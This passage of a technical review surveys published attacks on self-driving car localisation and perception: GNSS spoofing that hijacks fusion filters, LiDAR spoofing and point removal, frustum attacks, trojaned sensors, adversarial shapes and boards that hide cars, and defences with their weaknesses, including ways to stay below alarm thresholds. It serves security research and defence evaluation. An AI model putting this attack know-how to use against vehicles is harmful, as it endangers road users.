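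A replayed recording also does not react when the car steers, so the researchers ran Apollo's steering controller and adjusted the recorded data to match its commands. The attack success rates were 97.0% and 93.9%. They also ran the complete Apollo system in a driving simulator with artificial LiDAR noise. The simulated car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other, at only 1 m/s. These tests make it credible that a false estimate would move the car, but they provide less evidence about whether an attacker could produce that estimate on a real road.

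It is also unclear how many other systems are vulnerable. The attack always succeeded against two other public Kalman filters, but random offsets also pushed those filters past the off-road distance more than 95% of the time. Both had position errors of over a metre without any attack, so they are poor stand-ins for a commercial system. The researchers had no access to the software of companies such as Waymo. They exclude Tesla's Autopilot, which uses lane markings to stay in its lane. In an account in Synced (2021), they report notifying 29 companies before publication. Seventeen had begun to investigate, and one was working on a fix.

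Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) dispute Shen and colleagues' explanation of when the filter is vulnerable. Shen and colleagues found no significant link between the inertial readings and take-overs. *The Ghost Navigator*, the 2025 paper, used noise-free synthetic data to isolate the effect of the car's motion, and identified acceleration and high-speed cruising as vulnerable states. The car's acceleration enters the matrix that the filter uses for prediction, so it affects how errors and uncertainty carry over from one moment to the next. The researchers timed their attack by the car's motion, so no vehicle had to tail it continuously. The attack had success rates of 82% for making the car leave the road and 73.5% for making it enter the oncoming lane. The researchers also report tests on actual vehicles.

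In the same comparison, FusionRipper reached only 59.5% and 45.5%. These rates differ from the 2020 results probably because the settings and test conditions differed, and the gap is a reason not to treat 97% as a general success rate. The study still adds evidence that take-over is a real weakness, because a second group produced it on more than one fusion system.

### Checking the position against the lane lines

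The most direct defence is to detect the counterfeit signal in the receiver, which can monitor signal strength or use several antennas to check the directions from which signals arrive. Shen and colleagues caution that advanced spoofers can evade some of these methods. Cryptographic authentication would prevent attackers from fabricating signals, but it requires changes to satellites and receivers, and attackers could still record and replay genuine signals. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) also recommends checking arrival angles, because a spoofer can keep the false track consistent with the car's motion and the road network, so that a fusion filter has no contradiction to detect.

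More reliable LiDAR positioning would make the vulnerable periods rarer, but Shen and colleagues thought this would take a technical breakthrough. As a short-term measure, they proposed comparing the fused position with the lane lines that a camera detects. This comparison has to remain separate from the filter, because if a position estimate from the camera were also fused, an attacker might take over the filter in the same way.

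Members of the group later built this check. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, calculate the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from the fused position and the map and once from the camera. About 20 times a second, they update a running sum S of the disagreement, in metres:

S ← max(0, S + |D_fused − D_camera| − 0.6).

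The alarm sounds when S exceeds 0.1. In normal driving the two distances differed by less than 0.6 m, so S stayed at zero. A steady difference of 0.65 m adds 0.05 to S at each comparison and triggers the alarm at the third, while any difference above 0.7 m triggers it at once.

After an alarm, the car brakes and is meant to stop in its lane, because its position estimate is too unreliable for finding the roadside. It still has to steer while braking, and the alarm does not indicate whether the fused position or the camera is wrong. The system therefore gives less weight to whichever has recently placed the car further from the lane centre. When the researchers instead let the car keep steering by the fused position as it braked, more than 75% of the attacks on one highway recording still succeeded, although the system had detected them all.

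With the full response, the check detected all 562 simulated attacks on recorded drives, raised no false alarms and always stopped the car inside its lane. The researchers chose the alarm settings on these same recordings, but the check also detected every attack and raised no false alarms on a separate night drive. A false alarm stops the car in traffic, so a service covering millions of miles would need a very low false-alarm rate, which a handful of drives cannot establish. In a car park test at up to 4 m/s, a car-sized vehicle using the system stopped within 10 cm of the lane centre. The researchers added the attack in software and took the lane lines from the map, so this test used neither a transmitted false signal nor camera lane detection.

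They also considered an attacker who knows the alarm settings and stays just below them. Such an attacker could normally move the car 0.7 m undetected, roughly to the lane line. By exploiting a rare moment when the camera badly misjudges the lines, the attacker could reach 1.06 to 1.14 m on the local roads and 1.23 to 1.29 m on the highways. These distances are below the study's attack goals of 1.3 m and 1.9 m, and the researchers consider such precise control unrealistic. But the goals depend on road width. The 2020 study used a narrower lane and put the distance for leaving a local road at 0.895 m, which the worst undetected local cases would exceed.

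The researchers simulated an attack on the camera alone, using a deceptive patch on the road that distorts the detected lane lines. The car strayed only 8 cm on average during the emergency stop, because the system gave the distorted lines less weight. The researchers did not test a coordinated attack on the camera and the fused position, which could defeat the comparison. Their reasons were that nobody had demonstrated one and that the unpredictable timing of a take-over would make it hard to arrange.

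The check also switches off where there are no lane lines, as at many intersections. Shen, Luo and colleagues consider this a small gap because only 15 of 1,813 simulated attacks succeeded in such places and the attacker could not choose where a take-over would happen. The findings of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues weaken that argument. If accelerating from a standstill or out of a turn makes the filter vulnerable, an attacker would expect take-overs at intersections, where lane lines are most often missing.

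### When the LiDAR position is false

FusionRipper has to make the fusion system reject a correct LiDAR position. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) instead falsifies the LiDAR position, using laser signals sent from the roadside to add points to the scan or remove real ones.

LiDAR positioning shifts and rotates each new scan until it fits a map or earlier scans. Each surface helps fix the position mainly in the direction it faces. The car can use a long wall beside the road to measure its distance from the wall, but not how far it has travelled along it. It may depend on a few other objects to measure the distance travelled, and if they all lie in the same direction, a single device can corrupt them together. The researchers calculate how strongly each point supports the least-supported part of the position estimate, then look for places where the most important points fall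 within the roughly 80° of the scan that one device can affect. In simulation, a device placed by this method caused average errors of 11 to 14 m, compared with about 1 m for random placement.

They then attacked a moving ground vehicle outdoors. Removing points caused position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 m, depending on which of three positioning algorithms the vehicle used. Adding a false wall caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 m, so the paper's headline claim of more than 4.2 m for all three algorithms applies only to removal. The researchers had limited the LiDAR's range to 50 m to make some parts of the course more vulnerable than others. A car using the full range would also have landmarks beyond 50 m to rely on.

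These are measurements on a real vehicle, which the FusionRipper study lacks, but the vehicle located itself by LiDAR alone, so the experiment does not show that the attack would defeat a system like Apollo's. A Kalman filter whose estimate has low uncertainty would probably reject a sudden jump of 4 m, though it might accept a gradual drift. If the filter rejects the LiDAR position, however, it loses its most frequent position correction and its estimate becomes less certain, which is the condition an attacker using FusionRipper waits for. Neither study tests the two attacks together.

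Nagata and colleagues suggest fusion with inertial sensors and LiDARs that mark their own pulses so that they can recognise false ones. Position estimates from inertial sensors drift, so they are useful only during a short attack. The lane-line check could catch a sideways error from any source, including a corrupted LiDAR. It would miss an error along the road, because the lines look the same a few metres further on. The car could then look for a stop line or a traffic light in the wrong place.

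## False LiDAR points placed in line with a real vehicle

False laser signals can corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, as in SLAMSpoof, or make its LiDAR detect an object that isn't there. A car that also has a camera should be harder to deceive, because the image shows nothing where the false object appears. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, confirmed this for attacks that ignore the camera. They then overcame this defence by placing the false points directly in front of or behind a real vehicle, which they called the frustum attack.

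### Spoofing that ignores the camera

Creating a phantom vehicle is hard even when LiDAR is the only sensor. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) fed recorded spoofing signals into Apollo's LiDAR software, and none of the patterns they tried produced an obstacle. A real car about 7 m ahead returned far more points, over a much wider angle, than their false signal. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) got around this by imitating cars partly hidden behind others, which also return few points. Their goal was a phantom vehicle 5 to 8 m ahead, near enough to make a fast car brake hard.

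Hallyburton and colleagues call such attacks naive because the attacker ignores what the other sensors record. They repeated the attacks with 10 to 200 false points. With 60 points or more, the attacks had a consistently high success rate against all three LiDAR-only detectors. Fusion mostly protected against them. Against three of the four fusion models, they generally succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts, and against some in fewer than 1%. The fourth model, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

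### One image, many distances

The frustum attack exploits the division by distance in the camera formula. An object of width W at distance Z has an image width of

w = fW/Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels. At a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide at 20 m spans 700 × 1.8/20 = 63 pixels. An object 0.9 m wide at 10 m spans 700 × 0.9/10, which is also 63.

The box that an image detector draws around a car gives the car's direction but not its distance. Extending the edges of the box outwards from the camera forms a pyramid-shaped region, the frustum, and every point inside it projects into the box. A false cluster of LiDAR points anywhere in the frustum therefore appears to match an object in the image, although that object is the real car.

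Cars vary little in size, so a system could notice that the box is too large or too small for the claimed distance. But an overlap test tolerates large errors in distance. Suppose the false car is as large as the real one and their boxes have the same centre. The farther car's box is then smaller in both width and height by the ratio of the two distances. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, the boxes match until one car is √2 times as far away as the other. A false car anywhere from about 18 to 35 m away would therefore match a real car at 25 m, and one anywhere from about 35 to 71 m away would match a real car at 50 m. This agrees with the study's finding that attacks succeed more often on distant targets, although distant cars also return fewer genuine points.

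Some fusion models do not make this comparison. Frustum PointNet detects a car in the image, then passes the LiDAR points in its frustum to a network that outputs a single 3D box. In one test, the researchers scattered 20 false points at random about 7 m behind a real car that had 238 points of its own, and the network placed the car at the false position. They call this a translation, because a phantom car appears as the real one disappears.

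### What the 75 million scenarios measured

The study covers eight perception algorithms, three that use LiDAR alone and five that combine it with a camera. Of those five, Frustum PointNet and a related model use an image detector to select the LiDAR points to examine, two others use mid-level fusion, and Apollo uses late fusion. The researchers tested Apollo separately. They tested the other seven by adding false points to recorded street scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, in more than 75 million combinations. Each combination used 2 to 200 false points, placed from 10 m closer to the sensor than a real vehicle to 30 m beyond it.

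The attacker could use nearly any vehicle at 15 to 40 m to create a phantom against all seven algorithms. For every algorithm except EPNet, the attack could also hide about half of the vehicles at 35 m that the algorithm would otherwise have detected. The researchers give no separate rate for displaced objects, but in Frustum PointNet every phantom is also a displacement, because the model outputs only one object per frustum.

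These figures are not directly comparable with the 1% and 5% for naive spoofing. The naive rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the frustum rate is the share of vehicles for which at least one combination of point count and distance succeeded. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success would have a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 independent tries. The frustum attack is clearly stronger than that, because the smallest successful cluster averaged fewer than 20 points for nearly all the algorithms. But an attacker on the road cannot try hundreds of combinations on the same frame and keep the best.

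### From one frame to a moving object

A phantom that appears in only one frame rarely affects a car, because tracking software requires repeated detections. The researchers therefore fed Frustum PointNet's detections into a Kalman filter at five per second, with a chi-squared test to reject implausible jumps. In the first scene, a real car stood 35 m away at an intersection. Over two seconds, they placed ten clusters of 65 points behind it, changing the distance each time to imitate a car accelerating towards the victim. The system detected and accepted eight of the ten, and the resulting track predicted a collision about a second later.

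In the second scene, the victim followed another car on a highway at the same speed. Five clusters of false points in one second, each slightly farther away, made the car ahead appear to accelerate. Adaptive cruise control would then speed up, although the real car was no farther away. The researchers inferred this response from the track and did not simulate the cruise control. They also chose both scenes. A model that allows only one object per frustum helps the attacker, because the real car cannot appear alongside the false one and expose the conflict.

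To test Apollo, the researchers recorded a simulated drive, added a false object in front of a real car, ran the software on the altered recording and replayed its commands in the simulator. Apollo detected the false object, braked hard and stopped in its lane. This is a single scenario, but it extends the result to late fusion in a complete driving system. The researchers had also planned to test false objects behind the real car, but they dropped the plan because Apollo could barely take evasive action even when a simulated car drove straight at it.

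### Defences designed for naive spoofing

Hallyburton and colleagues tested three published defences against nearly 25,000 attacks each. CARLO, which rejects an object if many laser pulses seem to pass through it, failed to stop 99.8% to 100% of the successful attacks on the four fusion models. SVF, which adds a front-view confidence score to each LiDAR point, failed to stop 90.3% on the one LiDAR-only model they adapted to it. Both defences let most of these attacks through because the false points share a line of sight with a real car, so few pulses pass through the phantom, and from the front it looks like part of the car.

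CARLO also made a new attack possible. If an attacker places random points behind a real car, laser pulses seem to have passed through the car, so CARLO rejects it as fake. With 200 points, this attack worked on more than 40% of cars 50 m away.

The results for Shadow-Catcher, which examines the empty region behind an object, are harder to interpret. It missed between 57.8% and 90.5% of the attacks on the fusion models and rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. With Frustum PointNet it rejected 97% of real objects and only 42% of false ones, so it was worse than chance at telling them apart. The researchers had to rebuild the defence because no code was available. They attribute its poor results to the original evaluation, which used the true outlines of objects and tuned settings on the test data. That is a reasonable criticism, but a fault in the rebuilt version could also explain the results.

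They did not test a fourth defence, LIFE, which compares camera and LiDAR data, but they argue from its design that it would miss the frustum attack. LIFE's developers had reported that it often fails when false points lie behind or very near real objects.

### What the laser experiments showed

The results above came from recorded or simulated data, but Hallyburton and colleagues also ran a physical experiment. They placed a spoofing device behind a parked car and aimed it over the roof at a VLP-16, an older 16-beam LiDAR. They moved a stable cluster of false points towards and away from the car, then repeated the test with the car moving. The LiDAR and the spoofing device stayed still throughout. The experiment confirms that a laser can place false points at chosen distances in line with a vehicle, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody had yet done this to a moving LiDAR.

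The attack's success depends just as much on the LiDAR model. To put a point at a chosen distance, the attacker must predict when the LiDAR will fire in that direction, because the LiDAR calculates distance from the delay between firing a pulse and receiving one. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine LiDARs and found that an attacker could inject a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16, the model used in nearly all earlier experiments. Newer models may fire at slightly random moments or mark their own pulses so they can recognize them (pulse fingerprinting). On the VLP-16, an improved device injected more than 6,000 points, 30 times the limit that the frustum study assumed.

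The frustum attack is less demanding than most because a random cluster of points works almost as well as the outline of a car, but the cluster must still be at roughly the right distance. If the LiDAR's firing time shifted unpredictably by 100 nanoseconds, the points would scatter over 15 m, probably too widely to resemble a vehicle. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues caution that the newer LiDAR features may protect less than earlier researchers expected, but they did not test false points in line with a real vehicle.

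On newer LiDARs, removing real points is easier than adding false ones because the attacker doesn't need to control the distance of the false readings. The attacker floods the sensor with rapid pulses, which replace the true readings with false ones at scattered distances. This high-frequency removal works without knowing when the sensor fires, though fingerprinting severely limits it.

### At 60 km/h and from 110 m

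Until 2025, no published laser attack had worked on a vehicle moving faster than about 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues then built a roadside device that automatically tracks an approaching LiDAR, and tested it on a private road (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h, and the attack began when the car was about 110 m away. With one newer LiDAR, the detector missed a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m from the person. Braking from 60 km/h takes that distance even with no reaction time, so a car relying on this LiDAR could not have stopped in time.

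The researchers also developed a stronger removal attack that uses partial knowledge of the scan's timing to target LiDARs with fingerprinting. At 60 km/h, it succeeded every time beyond 40 m but only half the time between 20 and 30 m. In that closer range, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of cases without an attack, so the attack seems to have made no difference. A car that first detects a pedestrian at 30 m has about 0.6 seconds to begin braking to stop in time. The evidence that removal would cause a collision with this kind of LiDAR is therefore much weaker than the 100% success rate beyond 40 m suggests.

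The team tested false-object injection on an older LiDAR with a predictable scan. With the car moving at 60 km/h, they injected a false wall that averaged about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 m from it. That is far more than the frustum attack needs, and it resolves the doubt about moving victims, at least for older sensors. But the wall was not in line with a real vehicle, and the experiment had no camera.

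Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, avoided the timing problem by using mirrors to redirect a LiDAR's own pulses. If a pulse travels 10 m to a mirror and 5 m on to a wall, and returns the same way, the LiDAR records a point 15 m away in the direction of the mirror. Random timing and fingerprinting should not expose this, because the returning pulse is genuine. The false points caused emergency braking in a test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle drove no faster than 8 km/h in the recorded trials. The attacker also has to set up the mirror in a suitable place in advance.

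### Adding the camera to Autoware

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, an older version of the software. The vehicle normally stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car, but during the removal attack it hit the inflatable at a speed the team had limited to 5 km/h. In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, a false wall stopped the vehicle for as long as the attack lasted. The researchers conclude that sensor fusion is far from a sufficient defence, but these tests provide no direct evidence about fusion because their object detection used LiDAR alone.

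Members of the same group then tested fusion in simulation. In *Poster: Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2025) used the newer Autoware Universe and removed LiDAR points at the rates measured in the driving experiments. The simulated car hit a parked vehicle in all five runs with LiDAR alone and in all five with each of two camera-LiDAR configurations. With only five runs per configuration, a true collision rate of 60% would still produce five collisions about 8% of the time.

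The result is still convincing because of how the software is designed. Autoware groups LiDAR points into clusters, projects each cluster onto the image, and accepts it as an object if it overlaps a camera detection enough. Its neural-network detectors also depend on the point cloud. Once the parked car's points are gone, a correct camera detection of the car has no effect, as under the "both" rule in the two-detector example. In the account by Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues, the link between missing LiDAR points and a collision likewise depends on LiDAR dominating the fusion, so a system that can also brake for a camera detection might have stopped.

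The overlap test would probably accept a frustum attack too, because a false cluster in line with a real car overlaps that car's box. The study did not test this.

### An attacker inside the sensor

An attacker who can alter the LiDAR's data after the measurement does not need a laser, and random firing times do not prevent the attack. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers malicious code or hardware that reaches the sensor through a supplier or a software update. The attacker knows the sensor's data format and specifications but has no access to the camera or the driving software, and does not know in advance where the sensor is mounted on the car. To avoid detection by simple integrity checks, the attacker changes measured distances but not the angles of the laser beams.

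The frustum attack works within that restriction because changing only a point's distance moves it along its line of sight. The simulated malware uses a small detector to find vehicles in the LiDAR data, waits for a suitable target, then shifts the target's points and fills the gap with plausible background. Although the detector was unreliable, tracking candidates over several frames let the malware choose a real object 95% of the time.

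The researchers ran this on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes, another public driving dataset, with fixed settings and little tuning. Their results are therefore a better guide to how often a planned attack succeeds than the earlier study's best-case figures. The table also includes two defences they propose. One keeps a separate confidence score for each sensor and rejects an object when the scores diverge. The other estimates distances from the camera image, tracks objects using the camera alone, and compares those tracks with the LiDAR's.

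| System | KITTI scenes made unsafe | nuScenes scenes made unsafe | Extra real objects lost per KITTI frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 65% | 67% | 0.50 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 60% | 57% | 0.28 |
| With separate confidence scores | 35% | 41% | 0.53 |
| With separate tracks | 0% | 1% | 0.41 |

Adding a camera in the usual way barely helped. Separate scores caught some attacks, but the shifted points still matched the camera's box, so the sensors often still agreed. Separate tracks worked much better because they include distance, which a flat box lacks. They still left 14% of KITTI scenes unsafe against a different attack, which plays recorded LiDAR data backwards. The paper's introduction gives a figure of "under 5%" for all attacks.

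"Unsafe" here covers only scenes in which the software perceives a danger that does not exist. A real car that disappears from view does not count, so the 0% means the attack caused no false emergencies. When the two sensors' tracks disagree, this defence removes the object as false, even if the attacker has moved or erased a real one. The study did not test how many of those losses would end in a collision.

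## False objects on which several sensors agree

The frustum attack leaves the camera image untouched, so a system that compares distances between sensors can still detect it. Three other attacks try to deceive every sensor at once, which would leave no correct detection to contradict the false ones. Two hide a real obstacle so that no detector registers it. The third is meant to make a camera and a LiDAR both detect a car or pedestrian that isn't there. The evidence ranges from road tests with real sensors to edited recordings.

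### One shape that two detectors miss

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single physical change that would affect both sensors. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects the LiDAR. A change in shape, such as a dent in a traffic cone, affects both because it moves the points where laser pulses land and alters the object's outline and shading in the image. The researchers used a program to move the corners of an ordinary object's digital mesh by up to 2 cm along each axis until neither detector found the object. They left the colour unchanged to keep the object inconspicuous.

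Each detector produces a confidence score for the region that contains the object. The program searches for the shape S that minimises

C_camera(S) + C_LiDAR(S) + λR(S),

averaged over many small shifts and rotations. R penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print, and any part that would lie below the road, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Apollo and Autoware, the two driving systems under attack, use late fusion with hand-written rules. The program cannot optimise through these rules, so it minimises the sum of the two detectors' scores instead. If neither detector reports the object, no fusion rule can recover it, not even one that accepts a detection from either sensor. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so their success rates are a minimum for any particular rule.

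### Sensing steps without a usable gradient

The search needs a gradient to determine whether moving a corner of the mesh slightly will raise or lower the confidence scores. Physical sensing provides no gradient, and reprinting an object and driving past it for each of a thousand attempts is impractical. Cao and colleagues therefore used rendering programs that calculate the image and the laser returns from the mesh and also yield gradients. They used the car's calibration to put the object in the same place in the simulated image and point cloud.

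The LiDAR software creates a less obvious problem. To save time, it divides space into cells and gives the neural network summaries, such as the number of points in each cell. If a point moves 1 mm within its cell, the count doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. If the point crosses the boundary, the count jumps. The researchers replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth approximation. In one dimension, for a cell of width 1 centred at c, a point at x counts as

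½ − ½ tanh(μ(|x − c| − ½)).

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and μ controls its steepness. The result is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside, with a smooth transition at the boundary. In three dimensions, the program multiplies the values for the three directions.

Linear interpolation between cell centres is inaccurate, although it would also be smooth. A point 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 away from its cell's centre in the three directions would count as only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 of a point in that cell, and the rest would go to neighbouring cells. The steep curve assigns nearly all of the point to its own cell. But if the curve is too steep, it is almost flat away from the boundary, so its slope gives the search little guidance. In a trial on 20 scenes, the success rate fell from 100% to 60% when the curve was ten times steeper, and to 75% when it was ten times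 shallower.

The researchers tested the attack on 100 KITTI street scenes with the object rendered 7 m ahead. Both of Apollo's newest detectors missed the optimised cone in every scene. Random dents of similar size worked in only 8% of scenes, and a search without gradients in 9%, so the optimisation accounts for most of the effect. Across three types of object and four pairs of detectors, the success rate was between 91% and 100%. Objects made for one pair also went undetected by the others about 75% of the time. These conditions favour the attack, because the attacker has recordings of the target road and the researchers apparently optimised a new object for each scene.

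### From the printed object to the simulated crash

Cao and colleagues never tested a full-size object against both sensors on a road. Early in the project, they drove a car with a LiDAR around an altered, printed cube 75 cm wide. An older Apollo detector found an ordinary box of that size in 84 of 99 LiDAR frames, but the altered cube in only one of 108. The researchers then lost access to the car. To test both sensors together, they built a model road at a scale of 1:6.67 and scaled up the measurements. Apollo's detectors found a normal miniature cone at 19 of 20 positions and missed the altered one at 18 of 20.

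The miniature test is the only one in which a real camera and a real LiDAR recorded the same altered object. All 20 positions lay within a patch equivalent to 40 cm square, about 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors. The researchers chose this patch because the detectors found the normal cone most reliably there. They give the braking distance at 25 mph as 7 m, so a car at that speed would still hit a cone it first detected at 3 m. The evidence for distances of 5 to 35 m, where detection could still prevent a crash, comes from rendered objects, which the detectors missed more than 95% of the time.

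The 100% collision rate comes from a driving simulator. Apollo drove along a single-lane road at 30 km/h and hit the altered cone in all 100 runs, but stopped for a normal cone every time. Both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, according to the logs. The runs used the same road, object and speed, and differed only slightly in timing and path. They show that the attack works reliably in that setting, but not how often it would work on other roads.

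Standard defences gave only partial protection. Smoothing the camera and LiDAR data reduced the attack's success rate with the cone to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect. Retraining the camera detector on altered benches reduced the success rate with benches to 69%. The team reports in a later poster that it had informed 31 companies by January 2022, and that 18 had replied and begun to investigate.

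### Newer detectors that fuse learned features

Cao and colleagues left fusion by neural network for future work. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried the attack on two detectors that fuse inputs this way, using one altered traffic cone for all scenes. It succeeded in 73% of cases against DeepInteraction but in only 3% against BEVFusion. Requiring one shape to work in every scene may explain part of the drop, and the researchers may also have tuned the older attack less thoroughly than their own.

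Their own attack changes the cone's colour as well as its shape. It also inserts the altered cone into the nine or ten earlier LiDAR scans that these detectors combine with the current one, because an unaltered cone in those scans could give the object away. It succeeded in all cases against DeepInteraction and in 81% against BEVFusion. Every test was digital. The most informative experiment altered the camera data and the LiDAR data separately:

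| Altered data | BEVFusion's average confidence in the cone | DeepInteraction's average confidence in the cone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| LiDAR only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The researchers count the cone as hidden when the confidence falls below 0.3. The camera data alone produce nearly the whole effect against DeepInteraction, while the LiDAR data produce most of it against BEVFusion. An attack on two sensors can therefore work mainly through one of them, which would go unnoticed without comparing their separate effects. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) also reports a single plausible object that degrades both camera-only and camera-LiDAR detectors.

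### Two boards against three sensors

A third sensor can defeat an attack designed for two. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, tested an earlier attack that hides a car by placing a printed object on its roof. In 100 KITTI scenes, the camera detector found the car 1% of the time and the LiDAR detector 51% of the time, but a simulated radar always found it. The attack therefore never succeeded under a rule that accepts a detection from any sensor.

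Zhu and colleagues then designed a flat board with metal foil and a printed colour pattern that affects radar too. The pattern changes the pixels that the camera detector relies on. The board also reflects laser pulses, which adds LiDAR points near the car, and it blocks some of the points that the car itself would produce. At the right angle, the foil deflects part of the radar signal to the side, so less energy returns from the car behind the board.

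The board can hide the car from radar by blocking only the parts that reflect most strongly, because radar software reports an object only if its echo exceeds a threshold based on the background noise. Lowering the threshold would make the car easier to detect, but reflections from trees, buildings and lamp posts would cause more false alarms.

One board can affect all three sensors because its properties can be adjusted almost separately. In simulations, the board's position strongly affected every detector, its angle strongly affected only radar, and its colour pattern affected only the camera. The researchers therefore searched for positions first, then adjusted the angle and pattern, and removed any part of the boards that contributed little. As in the 2021 attack, the program minimised the sum of the detectors' confidence scores, with an added penalty for the number and size of the boards.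 Position mattered most. In the KITTI scenes, the full method succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 1% when positions were random and the program still optimised everything else.

### What the road test measured

For the road test, the researchers drove a car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar towards a black sedan, from 30 m away to 5 m away. They repeated the drive several times in two places. Drones held two boards, with a combined area of about a quarter of a square metre, between the car and the sedan. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found the sedan.

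| Condition | Camera | LiDAR | Radar | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boards (343 frames) | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards (351 frames) | 7% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

The reported success rate of 90% is the share of frames in which all three detectors missed the sedan. This is a strict test because a single detection counts as a failure of the attack, while most fusion rules need more than one. No detector found the sedan beyond 15 m. At least one found it in 5% of frames at 10 to 15 m and in 24% at 5 to 10 m.

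The collisions happened only in software. When the researchers fed the detections into Apollo's planning software, it stopped 8 m short of the sedan without the boards and collided with it in both places when the boards were present. The late detections might have been enough to prevent a collision at low speed. At 20 mph, the speed of the fastest test drive, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 5.7 m to stop, so a car that responded to a first detection at 10 m would have had about half a second to begin braking. But Zhu and colleagues point out that tracking software may discard such scattered detections as false alarms, and this precaution would use up the time the car needed, as the braking delay did in Tempe.

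This is the strongest physical evidence for any of the three attacks, because real sensors of every kind recorded the scene from a moving car. The effective sample is smaller than 351 frames, because successive frames from one drive are very similar. The researchers also report no drives with plain boards in the same positions, so it is unclear how much the optimised pattern and angle contributed.

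Even with position errors of 15 cm and angle errors of 12°, the combined detectors found the sedan in only about 10% of frames. The drones stayed within about 10 cm and 5° on average. In another test, the researchers attached the boards to the target car and disguised them as advertising. Each detector found the car in at most 6% of 138 frames. This version needs no drones, but the attacker must own the target car or have access to it.

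Zhu and colleagues also optimised boards for six systems that fuse sensor data inside neural networks. In simulation, these systems went from always finding the car to finding it at most 10% of the time. BEVFusion, which almost always detected the altered cone in the later test by Cui and colleagues, found the car only 8% of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that a board at a chosen position changes the point cloud more than a 2 cm dent does. As a defence, Zhu and colleagues retrained the detectors to depend less on the vulnerable positions, but the attack still succeeded half the time.

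### Does the 85.5% depend on the camera?

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes an attack that would create a phantom object instead of hiding a real one. The attacker would choose a position for the phantom and use the sensors' calibration to work out which camera pixels the phantom should fill. An infrared laser would project a picture onto a surface such as the road, where the camera records it, while another device injects matching LiDAR points. An early-fusion system would then combine the false points with the false image features, as it does for a real object.

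Khan and Hasan tested this idea digitally by adding an image patch and a LiDAR cluster to 400 KITTI recordings, at matching positions 20 to 40 m ahead. They counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported the right type of object at the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. Attempts succeeded for 176 of 200 false vehicles (88%) and 166 of 200 false pedestrians (83%), or 85.5% overall.

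The detector they name, PointPillars, normally uses only LiDAR data, so the result raises the same doubt as the simulated forgery in the review by Khan and colleagues. This time the researchers do describe a fusion pipeline, which attaches image features to each LiDAR point before PointPillars processes them. Such a design is possible, since PointPainting works on the same principle. But they name no network for extracting the image features, and they report their results as those of a pre-trained PointPillars model. In the caption of one example, they attribute the phantom to the injected LiDAR points and don't mention a forged image.

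A comparison could have settled this with little extra work, because the edited scenes already exist, but the paper reports no results for the points alone, the image patch alone, or the two in different places. If the points alone also succeeded in 85% of scenes, the image patch contributed almost nothing and the attack was ordinary LiDAR spoofing. If they succeeded in 5%, forged agreement explains most of the result. A real fusion system could plausibly show such a gap, since on most of their fusion models Hallyburton and colleagues found success rates below 5% when they spoofed LiDAR without regard to the camera. The published figure is consistent with both possibilities, so it does not show that forged agreement made the difference.

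The pedestrian result is also sensitive to the confidence threshold. The successful pedestrian phantoms had a median confidence of 0.56, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 would have reduced the success rate from 83% to about 42%. The researchers do not report how often the detector finds real pedestrians at the same distances, so it is unclear whether 83% is high.

The general argument is still sound, but it is true almost by definition. If an attacker could give every sensor exactly the data that a real pedestrian would produce, software could not use those data to tell the false pedestrian from a real one. The difficult part is producing the data on a road, and the experiment assumes that the attacker has already done so.

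### How much agreement proves

Agreement between sensors is good evidence when their errors are independent. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability that the detectors all report an object when one is there, divided by the probability that they all report one when nothing is there. If each detector finds 99% of real objects and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty places, as in the earlier example, the ratio is 0.99²/0.01² = 9,801 for two detectors and about 970,000 for three.

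Now suppose an attacker forges an object in a share q of empty places, and each forgery deceives all n detectors with probability s. The ratio becomes approximately

0.99ⁿ / (0.01ⁿ + qs).

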